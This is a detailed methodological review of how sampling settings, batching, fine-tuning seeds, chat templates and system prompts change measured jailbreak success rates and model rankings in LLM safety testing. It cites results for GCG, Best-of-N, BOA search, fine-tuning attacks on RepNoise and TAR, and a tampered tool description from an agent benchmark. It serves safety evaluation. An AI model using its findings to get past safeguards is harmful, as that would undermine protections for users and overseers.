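Batching may affect refusals more than other answers. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* compares responses to the same prompt when a server processes it alone and with others. In a local test, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and labels on capability tests in 0.14%. A 0.51% rate of change could reorder two models only if their scores were nearly equal.

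Effects can be larger when responses are long, because each additional token is another chance for a near tie between candidate tokens. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* describes a study from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation all affected greedy outputs. In one configuration, accuracy on the same task differed by up to 9% and response length by roughly 9,000 tokens. The study measured accuracy, not refusals, so it doesn't show how much an attack success rate would change.

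Anyone trying to reproduce a greedy result therefore needs a record of the hardware, batch size and software versions as well as the temperature. Larsen's runs used the software's default settings, with its options for exact repeatability switched off.

### How the decoding rule changes what a search can find

Temperature is one part of a decoding rule. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* also varies top-k and top-p, using a program called BOA that searches for any harmful response whose probability is above a threshold.

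BOA starts by drawing ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible responses token by token. A judge scores unfinished responses, and BOA follows the most promising branches first, for up to ten minutes per request. Its discovery rate is the share of requests for which it finds a harmful response.

This differs from the any-of-k rate. The threshold in the main tests is one ten-thousandth of the average probability of a response of the same length. The paper equates this with a jailbreak that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but any particular long response is already very improbable. If a typical 100-token response has a probability of 0.6%, as in the earlier example, the threshold is about one in 1.7 million. Many different harmful responses might pass it and could together be fairly common, but finding one doesn't show how common they are.

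On Llama 3.1 8B with its default sampling settings (top-p of 0.9 and temperature 0.6), BOA found a harmful response for 24.2% of 128 requests. With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. For 30 of the requests, BOA failed under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative.

If "Sorry" has a 99% probability as the next token, a top-p of 0.9 leaves no other token to choose, while a top-k of 5 keeps four alternatives, however improbable. BOA can then follow one of them to a harmful answer. Users would rarely see that answer, because the sampler would still pick "Sorry" about 99 times in 100. The jump from 24% to over 90% therefore shows how many harmful responses the default rule cuts off, and is probably larger than the difference in what users would receive.

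A model can still hold up under both rules. BOA found no jailbreaks for a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, a defence that trains a model to behave safely even when its internal activations are disturbed. With a top-k of 5, the rate rose only to 2.3%, or three requests.

The search also changed the order of the models. With ordinary sampling and the same number of processed tokens, Llama 3.1 8B looked safest, with a discovery rate of 11.7% compared with 14.1% for both Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B. With BOA, Llama looked least safe, at 24.2% compared with 21.1% for Qwen 3 and 16.4% for Qwen 2.5. The gaps are small, though. Llama was three requests below each Qwen model under sampling and four above Qwen 3 under BOA.

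The ranking calls for caution partly because BOA often ran out of time. It timed out on 69.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B but only 41.4% of requests to the larger Llama 3.1 70B, whose search tree was narrower and whose refusals were shorter. A timeout doesn't show whether a longer search would have found a jailbreak, so with a longer limit the rates could rise by different amounts and the order could change again.

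The paper lists one pair of results for prompts that attack methods had already produced, and greedy decoding and BOA put the two in opposite orders. A version of GCG with better-chosen target responses succeeded on 25.0% of requests to Llama 3.1 with greedy decoding and 39.1% with BOA. TAP, which uses a second model to write and prune a tree of prompts, succeeded on 13.3% of requests to Qwen 3 with greedy decoding and 46.9% with BOA. Because both the attack and the target model differ, these results don't establish which attack is better, but they show that the gap between greedy decoding and BOA can vary enough to reverse the order of two results.

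### Seeds in the training run

The experiments so far kept the model fixed and varied only its responses. A seed can also affect the model itself, for instance during fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much the fine-tuning seed matters in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

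One study fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions and answers, neither of which included safety-related questions. It repeated every training run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. It measured harmfulness as the share of 440 requests from the public set SORRY-Bench that each saved model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning on either set made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Resampling responses from a single model with a rate in that range would give a standard deviation of at most two percentage points, so the training seed probably changed how safe the models were.

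Fraser and colleagues also tested each model at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The average for the Llama models was always higher at 0.7, while Mistral showed no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped enough that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite. These results, together with the drop in compliance that Larsen found at temperature 1, make it hard to defend any general rule that a higher temperature makes models less safe.

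Defences against deliberate fine-tuning are a harder case, because an attacker can repeat the training and keep the most harmful result. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested two such defences, RepNoise and TAR, which aim to stop people from restoring harmful abilities to a model after its weights are public.

The original RepNoise tests used greedy decoding and kept the training data in a fixed order, which left no randomness. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results with the same code, then shuffled the data and ran each attack with five seeds. The published results fell within the new range, but at two of the three learning rates (the size of the training steps), the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The defence can therefore appear to work or fail depending on whether the tester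 reports a typical run or the worst one.

The TAR experiments measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons. The defended model started at about 25%, no better than guessing. The original paper reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before the defence, and the published gap between the attacks largely disappeared.

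These tests compare defended models with undefended ones, and attacks with each other. They don't rank RepNoise against TAR, because the two defences protect against different harms and are measured differently. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that, even with the training runs fixed, the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the choice of test set and judge.

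### Which responses, and which requests

Repeated sampling deals with only part of the uncertainty in an attack success rate. The software might have drawn other responses, but the test set might also have contained other requests. Suppose a tester picks R requests at random from some larger population and draws n responses to each. If p is a request's chance of a harmful answer, the variance of the measured one-response rate is

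Var(p)/R + E[p(1 − p)]/(nR)

where E means the average over requests. The first term comes from the choice of requests, and drawing more responses does nothing to reduce it. The second comes from the draw of responses and shrinks as n grows.

Beyer and colleagues give an example in which 75 of 150 requests succeed. The measured rate is 50%, and the 95% confidence interval for new requests of the same kind is 41.7% to 58.3%. If the tester sampled one response per request, this interval already includes the randomness of sampling, because the variance between requests and the variance from sampling add up to the ordinary binomial variance. In that case, Beyer and colleagues are wrong to say that sampling makes the true uncertainty larger still. The interval doesn't cover a mismatch between the test requests and those the model will receive in use, which they also mention.

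The benefit of extra responses depends on how p varies across requests. Suppose that in this example Var(p) is 0.20 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05. One response per request gives a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. Ten reduce it to 3.7, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to about 3.65. A tester who treated all 1,500 responses as independent would calculate 1.3 points, which is far too small.

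Testing more requests would reduce the uncertainty, but test sets are small. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used as few as 40 or 50 requests. With 25 successes in 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%, and narrowing it to 48% to 52% would take about 2,400 requests. They reanalyzed a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI and found that key results would have been inconclusive on public test sets alone. They acknowledge that a small set can be enough when two methods differ greatly.

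If a tester only wants to know which model does better on these particular 150 requests, the choice of requests adds no uncertainty. Enough repeated responses will then determine the one-response ranking as precisely as the tester wants, but that ranking may not hold for another set of requests.

### Comparing two models request by request

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare models that have answered the same requests. Suppose model E fails on 75 of 150 requests and model F on 60, with one response to each. The interval for F runs from about 32% to 48% and overlaps with E's, which might suggest that the difference of ten points could easily be chance. Whether that is so depends on which requests they failed on, as two hypothetical cases show:

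| | Both fail | Only E fails | Only F fails | Neither fails | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same failures | 55 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 3.7 to 16.3 points |
| Unrelated failures | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 | −1.2 to 21.2 points |

Each model has the same total in both rows. In the first row, the models disagree on only 25 requests, and E fails on 20 of them. In the second, they disagree on 75, and E fails on 45. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as the first would happen about once in 250 tests, and one at least as uneven as the second about once in nine.

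Testing both models on the same requests makes the difference between their rates more precise, because some requests are easy for both models to refuse and others are hard for both. Those requests move both rates up or down together, so they add uncertainty to each rate but little to the difference. This advantage would be lost if each model received a different random set of 150 requests.

Some disagreements will still come from the draw of responses. Larsen's flips imply that even a model compared with itself would disagree on some requests at temperature 1. The remedy is to draw several responses per request, calculate the difference d between the two models' success rates on each request, and average those differences. An approximate 95% interval is

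mean(d) ± 1.96 · SD(d)/√R

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the differences across requests. This treats the request as the unit, so extra responses make each d more precise without inflating the number of independent results. Giving both models the same seed doesn't pair their responses in any useful way, because the same random number can select different tokens when the probabilities differ.

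The same calculation works for comparing two attack methods on one target model, or two defences. When the attack or defence has its own seed, the interval describes only the particular prompts or trained models tested. Generalising to the method requires several independent runs of the attack or the training, as the nine-point spread in Fraser and colleagues' experiment shows.

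## Experiments that compare one response with many

In theory, a few extra responses per request can reverse the order of two models. Whether this happens with real models depends on how their success rates vary across requests. The most detailed test so far is *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025). (Tim Beyer also led the position paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations, with partly different co-authors.)

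The main experiments cover four small open models. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B are ordinary chat models, and the other two have extra protection. One is a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce something harmful. The other is a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to go back to refusing even after it has begun to comply.

The team ran five attack methods on the first 100 requests in HarmBench: GCG, PAIR, REINFORCE-GCG, BEAST and AutoDAN. REINFORCE-GCG is a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, BEAST builds a suffix by comparing many possible continuations, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to create new prompts from handwritten ones. The team stored every prompt that each attack tried, sampled responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7, and scored the responses from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT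 judge, counting scores above 0.5 as successes. They could then use these records to calculate what each attack would have achieved with different response budgets.

For GCG, the results were:

| Target model | 1 response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

The one-response figures probably come from greedy decoding, although they are labeled ASR@1. The paper describes its baseline as a single greedy response, and an appendix corrects the one-response rates using the judge's error rate on greedy responses. The two columns would then differ in both decoding rule and number of responses.

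The change of decoding rule probably matters much less. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found an average success rate of 16.4% for greedy responses and 14.1% for single samples. They report no significant difference (p = 0.063), but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to five points, so the two may still differ. Comparing the results prompt by prompt might have narrowed that interval. Even a five-point difference would be far too small to explain a rise from 20% to 87%.

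### One reversal among six pairs

With GCG, using fifty responses instead of one reverses the order of one of the six pairs formed by the four models. Llama 3.1 looks 17 points less safe than Gemma after one response but 8 points safer after fifty.

A gap of 8 points on 100 requests could be due to chance. If each model had received its own random set of requests, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −2 to 18 points. A paired test would be better because both models received the same requests, but it needs results for each request. The paper's tables have only totals. Given those totals, a paired test would find the gap significant at the 5% level only if no more than two requests had succeeded on Llama and failed on Gemma. The expected number would be about ten if successes on the two models were independent. The true number is probably lower, because the same requests tend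 to be hard on different models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

There is much stronger evidence that the two models respond differently to repeated sampling. Gemma's rate rose by 67 points and Llama's by 42. Even with separate sets of requests, chance would produce a difference that large between the increases less than once in a thousand tests. The data don't show which model is less safe at fifty responses, but they rule out an advantage for Gemma close to the 17 points it had at one response.

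A second table, which holds the data behind the paper's comparison of models, lists somewhat different rates for GCG and adds the other attacks:

| Attack | Gemma, 1 response | Llama 3.1, 1 response | Gemma, 50 responses | Llama 3.1, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 37% | 84% | 68% |
| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 61% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
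| BEAST | 9% | 21% | 27% | 52% |

The order under GCG reverses here too. The gap at fifty responses is again 8 points, but the gap at one response is smaller than before, at 7 points, and neither can be distinguished from chance without paired results. GCG's any-of-50 rate on Gemma is also 14 points lower than in the first table, which is more than the 8-point gap that determines the order at fifty responses.

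With REINFORCE-GCG, the models tie at one response and are 16 points apart at fifty, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 28 points. With BEAST, Llama is less safe at one response and clearly less safe at fifty. For this pair, the choice of attack therefore matters at least as much as the number of responses.

Five attacks and six pairs of models give 30 comparisons. The ranking reverses in only one other comparison, and that reversal is negligible. With BEAST, the circuit-breaker model goes from 1% to 3% and the deeply aligned model from 0% to 4%, so the two differ by a single request in both cases.

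The order of the attack methods was steadier. On each of the four models, no two of the five attacks traded places between one response and fifty, although some ties formed or broke. Two versions of GCG did trade places. The standard version searches for a prompt that makes one particular compliant opening likely, while an experimental version searches for one that makes the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1, the standard version led 37% to 29% at one response but trailed 79% to 84% at fifty. On the deeply aligned model, it led 4% to 1% at one response but trailed 52% to 55% at fifty. These leads are small, but the reversal is plausible, because a prompt that makes responses more varied helps only an attacker who samples several of them.

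### Two defences that look alike until the fiftieth response

A test can also mislead without reversing the ranking. In the first table, GCG's success rates against the two protected models are 2% and 4% with one response per request, a difference of two requests. With fifty responses, they are 11% and 52%. The 95% interval for that 41-point gap is about 29 to 53 points, so chance does not plausibly explain it. A tester who drew only one response per request would have concluded that the two models were about equally well protected.

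The gap between the circuit-breaker model and the deeply aligned one appears mainly with the two GCG attacks. In the second table, their any-of-50 rates are 12% and 37% with GCG, and 13% and 54% with REINFORCE-GCG. The rates are closer with PAIR (5% and 12%) and BEAST (3% and 4%), and the order reverses with AutoDAN (8% and 4%). The two defences also protect different underlying models, Llama 3 and Llama 2, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the defences.

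False positives could inflate any rate that counts a single success among fifty. To check, the team labelled 400 responses that the judge had scored as harmful. Among greedy responses, 59% of these verdicts were right. Among runs with only one positive verdict, where a false alarm does the most damage, 54% were. After correction, the any-of-50 rates for GCG fell by only one to three points, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. The reversal between Gemma and Llama survived, at 20% against 25% for one response and 70% against 62% for fifty. (The corrected one-response rates imply a precision of about 80%, which doesn't match the 59% in the text.)

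This correction probably removes too little. It estimates the chance that at least one positive verdict in a run was right by assuming that the judge's mistakes are independent, which makes that chance very high for runs with many positive verdicts. But a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may well misclassify similar answers.

### Asking again without an attack

Beyer and colleagues also sent requests to Llama 3.1 8B without any attack. Sampling 50 responses per request produced a harmful answer to 46% of the requests, and sampling 1,000 produced one for 65%. GCG with one response per request reached 37%, but its full 250 steps took about as much computation as sampling 23,000 responses, or about 92 per step.

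The any-of-50 rates for attacks therefore reflect repeated sampling as well as the attacks themselves. GCG's rate on Llama was 79%, but the same number of responses to unaltered requests would already have produced 46%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline, with the same settings and response budget as the attack, alongside a single-attempt baseline. When they sampled 100 responses to each unaltered request from Llama 2, they also found many more successes than with a single response, though the number depended heavily on the judge.

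The rate for unaltered requests rises slowly, with the share of unbroken requests falling from 54% at 50 responses to 35% at 1,000. If that trend continued as a power law, halving the share would take about 120 times as many responses, and the rate at 10,000 would be about 75%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found 74.0% for the same model at 10,000 responses, on a different set of requests. The close match is partly luck, but both experiments suggest that, for most plain harmful requests, this model usually refuses but sometimes complies.

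Sampling also accounts for much of some attacks' success. When the team tested the prompts from each stage of an attack separately, only GCG's, and to a lesser extent PAIR's, consistently improved on the first one. AutoDAN's and BEAST's mostly didn't, so their later prompts were often little more than extra chances to get a harmful response. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals, and the share of the remaining responses that were seriously harmful hardly changed on most models.

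The mix of searching and sampling that matched a standard attack's harm with the least compute used 100 to 200 responses. It made little difference whether those responses all came from the final prompt or from prompts throughout the search. The main experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but a smaller test of BEAST and PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B also showed large gains from sampling.

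### Why the peak is near temperature 1

The success rate from repeated sampling was highest at a temperature near 1. At lower temperatures, responses to the same request resemble each other, so sampling fifty adds little over sampling one. At higher temperatures, a model refuses less often but writes more nonsense, which doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request.

The second effect eventually outweighs the first because it builds up over the whole response. Whether a model refuses often depends on a few tokens near the start, while a coherent answer needs sensible choices throughout. If one badly chosen token were enough to make a 256-token answer incoherent, a 0.1% chance of a bad choice at each token would leave 77% of answers coherent, and a 1% chance would leave 8%. Real answers can stay coherent after an odd word, so the actual decline is less steep.

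The best temperature for an attacker should therefore depend on the model, the length of the answer, and any top-k or top-p limit that removes unlikely tokens. Beyer and colleagues used no such limits, and high temperatures damage answers most without them. A tester who wants the worst case has to try several temperatures, because neither the lowest nor the highest is sure to produce it.

### Whether three responses are enough

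Fifty responses per request is a lot for routine testing. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (April 2026), Luo and Gowda suggest three as a good balance between effort and coverage. They drew one to five responses per JailbreakBench prompt from distilgpt2, two small Qwen 2.5 models and a Gemma model, and used simple rules to decide whether a response was a refusal or looked harmful. The success rate rose with every model as they drew more responses, but the gains shrank.

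At every budget, the 95% bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, support a division between the two models that failed more often (distilgpt2 and the smaller Qwen) and the two that failed less often. The intervals overlap within each group, so the order there is uncertain. With three responses per prompt, attacks succeeded only 16 times against distilgpt2 and four times against Gemma. Four successes among 200 prompts is a rate of 2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%.

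Shrinking gains are weak evidence that three responses have found most of what there is to find. For independent draws with fixed probabilities, the expected gain from each extra response can never increase, whatever the model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of requests half the time, and to all other requests 1% of the time:

| Responses per request | Expected any-of-k rate |
|---|---|
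| 1 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 42.5% |

The second response adds 2.2 points and the fifth adds 1.1, so a chart that stopped at five would appear to be levelling off. Sampling three responses reveals most of the requests that fail half the time and almost none of the rest. That may be enough for a developer looking for common failures, but it would not have separated the two protected models in the GCG experiment with any confidence.

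### Best-of-N and prompts that work once

Best-of-N made repeated sampling prominent as an attack in December 2024. Its targets included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now more than two years old, so its success rates can't be used to judge today's products. Its experiments on why the attack worked are still useful because they separate the effect of changing a prompt from the effect of sending the same prompt again.

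Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had produced a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the share of new responses that were harmful ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 29% across six models. (The paper's introduction gives about 20%, probably because that figure also covers image and audio attacks, which averaged 25% and 15%.) At temperature 0, the average was 33%, and most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

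Their conclusion that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding reliable prompts is only partly right. A prompt that works 29% of the time is unreliable, but it is far better than a typical altered prompt. If typical altered prompts worked that often, the attack would have needed only a handful of attempts per request. The search finds unusually good prompts, and which of them get noticed depends on luck. One failed repetition is therefore very weak evidence against a reported jailbreak. A prompt that works 15% of the time will fail a single retry 85% of the time, but it has an 80% chance of working at least once in ten retries.

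In another test, they sent the unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 1. With the same number of attempts, Best-of-N had success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high on the three models they highlight. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Best-of-N reached 24%, which puts plain repetition at about 7%. At temperature 0, plain repetition gained almost nothing. In Beyer and colleagues' experiment, plain repetition reached 46% on Llama 3.1 8B with a tenth as many responses, so models differ widely in how vulnerable they are to it.

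Best-of-N still worked with greedy decoding, because each altered prompt gave the model another chance to fail. With 10,000 attempts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which changed the gap between the two models by 27 points.

The response budget also affected some models much more than others. Of the attacks that succeeded within 10,000 attempts, 53% to 71% succeeded within the first 100 on the Claude and GPT models, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A test that stopped at 100 attempts would have made the Gemini models look more robust relative to the others than the full test did. Later work examined how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues found that Best-of-N needed 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests to Llama 3.1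 8B, and their method had predicted 466 from the first 200.

Best-of-N is now also a standard stress test for defences. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) ran it with up to 7,200 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B, the final success rate was 98% without a defence and 14% with the paper's own method, which had the lowest rate of any defence at every budget reported. On Gemma 2 2B, four defences had final rates between 8% and 12%. All the final rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. If so, the best and worst of the four Gemma defences differ by only two requests. The smallest budget reported is 1,200 attempts, so these results can't show whether a one-response test would have ranked the defences in the same order.

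### The case for greedy testing

Greedy decoding is practical for testers because it needs only one response and one verdict per request, should give the same result every time, and removes one source of variation when they want to study another.

In tests of plain requests, generating and judging fifty responses takes about fifty times as much computation as one. Using only one response saves almost nothing when an attack has to search for its prompts. After 250 steps of GCG, fifty responses add about 0.2% to the computation. Even attacks that rely on sampling can be cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 Best-of-N attempts per request on GPT-4o at $9.

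Greedy responses, which are generated at temperature 0, can change with the batch size and the hardware, so repeatability is a weaker argument for using them than it seems. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper by Beyer's group about its software for robustness tests, compares greedy responses from Llama 3.1 8B when the model processes prompts one at a time and in batches. Only 19% of the 256-token responses were identical with a widely used software library, compared with 71% with the group's own code for batches. Many of the mismatches therefore came from the software.

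A sampled test can be about as repeatable as one without sampling if the tester keeps good records. The toolkit stores every setting, including the seeds, and the exact tokens that the model received at each step. The tokens matter because some chat templates insert the current date, so the same test can send a different prompt the next day. Seeds don't guarantee identical results on different hardware, but anyone with the stored responses can score them with a new judge without generating new ones. However, a full set of responses includes the harmful ones, which a tester may not want to publish.

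Most comparisons also don't need an exact match. Suppose a tester draws fifty responses to each of 100 requests, and the average of p(1 − p) across requests is 0.05. With new seeds, the one-response rate would typically change by about 0.3 percentage points. The any-of-50 rate varies more when it is calculated from exactly fifty draws. For a rate like Gemma's 87%, the standard deviation between repetitions could be as high as 3.4 points. Drawing more than fifty responses and averaging over the possible sets of fifty would reduce this variation.

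Nguyen and colleagues accept greedy decoding as a control but argue that it should not be the only test of a model that people will use with sampling. Comparing a greedy result with sampled ones shows whether a failure is part of the model's most probable behaviour or appears only in some draws. The greedy result alone is a poor measure of whether a change made a model safer, because it can stay the same when p falls a long way, or change when p barely moves.

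Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a curve of the success rate against the number of responses. The first point on a sampled curve is the one-response rate, so a tester who draws 50 responses can report both that rate and the any-of-50 rate from the same data. The tester can report the greedy result separately as a control.

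## Experiments that change the system prompt or chat template

The experiments described so far mostly varied the sampling and kept the text around an attack fixed. Testers also choose that text, which includes the system prompt and chat template, and changing it alone can move an attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

### Why the surrounding text affects refusals

A language model is first trained to predict ordinary text. Developers then train it on example conversations, which they usually arrange in a chat template, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues explain in *ChatBug* (2024). If one example is a refusal to write a phishing email, the refusal comes right after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Training makes "Sorry" more probable after that whole sequence of tokens, including the markers and any system prompt. Without the markers, the request looks more like a line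 from a web page, and the model may continue the page. An unusual system prompt also departs from the training examples, but less than missing markers do.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 by sending AdvBench's 520 requests to four open models with and without the template:

| Target model | Template, Llama Guard 2 as judge | No template, Llama Guard 2 | Template, refusal phrases | No template, refusal phrases |
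|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 5.6% | 90.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 24.0% | 65.2% |

These models are old, but the table shows a ranking reversal that depends on the judge. With Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify harmful text, as the judge, Llama 3 is safer than Vicuna with the template and about 10 points less safe without it. On 520 requests, that gap is too large to be due to chance. But if the judge only looks for refusal phrases, Vicuna is less safe with or without the template. Such a judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and a model may well produce more useless text without its template.

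Unfamiliar formatting can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. When Jiang and colleagues used Vicuna's template with Mistral, Mistral's attack success rate fell from 22.9% to 4.6%. Vicuna's rate rose from 3.7% to 37.9% with an OpenAI template. The account of training above explains why a change of format matters, but it doesn't let us predict the direction of the effect.

### Six ways to set up the same test

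The position paper by Beyer and colleagues includes a controlled test of such details. They ran GCG for 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and judged one response to the prompt from each step. A request counted as a success if any of those responses was harmful, so the success rates are any-of-k rates in which the prompt changes across the k attempts.

| Change from the reference setup | ASR |
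|---|---|
| None (Meta's template, strict token filter, 16-bit numbers) | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Token filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The token filter removes suffixes that no user could type, such as those containing the template's own markers. The 8-bit version stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory.

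With a system message, the rates run from 71% to 85%, but no single choice accounts for the whole range. The template row differs from the reference only in its template, which adds 8 points. The lowest rate comes from the change in precision, which subtracts 6. (The paper's text says that the Hugging Face run also used the other token filter, while its table lists the strict one. The filter alone made a difference of only one point.)

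Even the 8-point difference may be due to chance. If each setup had received its own 100 requests, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 19 points. GCG also involves randomness, and the table gives only one figure per setup. The 30-point drop without a system message is much harder to attribute to chance, with an interval of about 17 to 43 points.

A single invisible token can matter as much. Llama 2 begins each response with a space token, which the software doesn't add automatically. If the tester omits it, GCG optimizes for an opening that the model would hardly ever produce. Beyer and colleagues got a success rate of 91% with the token and 63% without. The 28-point difference comes from an error in the attack's code, and could easily make GCG rank below a weaker attack that doesn't depend on an exact opening.

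### Why removing a system prompt can help or hurt an attack

For Llama 3.1, the attack did worse without a system message. An older result for Llama 2 7B was the opposite. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced an attack that fills a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of persuasion with prompts meant to work on the target model. Its success rate is the share of those prompts that succeed.

| System prompt for Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 as judge | Llama Guard as judge |
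|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Helpfulness only | 82% | 93% |
| Original prompt, with safety instructions | 51% | 74% |

With GPT-4 as judge, adding a prompt about helpfulness (the middle row) lowered the rate by 10 points, and adding the safety instructions lowered it by another 31. With Llama Guard as judge, the reductions were 2 and 19 points. So most of the protection came from the original prompt's safety instructions. Meta later dropped that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so tests of Llama 2 with the original prompt and with the later default measure very different things.

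Removing Llama 2's original prompt took away an instruction to be safe. Beyer and colleagues treat Llama 3.1's system message as part of the developer's recommended setup rather than a defence, so removing it may mainly have made the format unfamiliar to the model. The attacks also differ. GCG has to make the model begin its response with particular words, which the missing message might have made harder, whereas *Rainbow Teaming* searches for readable prompts and can change its approach. Neither paper tests these explanations.

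### A safety prompt that helps some models more than others

If a system prompt raised or lowered every model's attack success rate by a similar amount, it would rarely affect the ranking. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of one safety prompt on 13 models working as agents with outside tools. In one of its 245 tasks, a user asks about shares in Johnson & Johnson, and a tampered tool description makes the agent look up Tesla instead. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted, so the rates aren't comparable with those for harmful answers. The team put the safety prompt at the start of the user's request, which models may treat differently from a system prompt.

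The safety prompt lowered the attack success rate for seven of nine proprietary models and raised it for the other two, one of them by only 0.01 points. It raised the rate for all four open models. The average over all models fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, which was not a significant change. If the direction of the change were unrelated to whether a model was open, a split this uneven would happen about once in 50 tests. But the four open models all come from Chinese developers and the nine proprietary ones from American companies, so differences in training could explain the split.

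OpenAI's o4-mini fell the most and Kimi K2 rose the most. Adding the reported changes to the main results takes o4-mini from 48.2% to 39.2% and Kimi K2 from 37.6% to 42.9%, which reverses their order. The new order is uncertain because this is the most extreme of 78 possible pairs and the gap after the change is less than 4 points. But the prompt clearly removed most or all of Kimi K2's 11-point advantage.

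The safety prompt also affected some attacks much more than others. Its instructions were to watch for dangerous commands and attempts to obtain passwords, and the success rates of attacks using malicious code and stolen credentials both fell by about 21 points. But the success rate of attacks that gave a malicious tool a name similar to a trusted one rose by 9 points. Whether the safety prompt looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on the mix of attacks in the test.

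### A hundred system prompts on one model

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested a much wider range of system prompts, but on only one model. They had another model write 100 realistic system prompts for Gemma 3 4B, including safety rules, personas, format limits and industry-specific instructions. With 2,622 test prompts at temperature 1, the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the system prompts.

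With so many test prompts, sampling error in each rate is about one point at most, so chance can't explain the range. The judge might explain some of it, because it counted any response as a success if it had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. A system prompt that changes the model's tone could lead it to refuse in different words, which the judge would count as a success. Some of the 100 prompts were also meant to make the model safer, and one category of test prompts was not harmful.

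Helm and colleagues chose Gemma because its rate without a system prompt was closest to the median of 79 models. Changing only the system prompt raised and lowered that rate substantially, so testing two models with different prompts could distort the comparison between them. The experiment can't show whether using the same system prompt for both models would change their order.

### Personas that change the order of models

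Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave the same system prompts to seven open models. Five of the prompts describe a personality, one for each trait in the Big Five model from psychology. The team prepared attack prompts under each model's default setup, then sent the same ones with each persona in place. They used greedy decoding and 50 AdvBench requests. These are the results for LAA, an attack that adjusts a suffix using the probabilities the model gives to its next tokens:

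| Target model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
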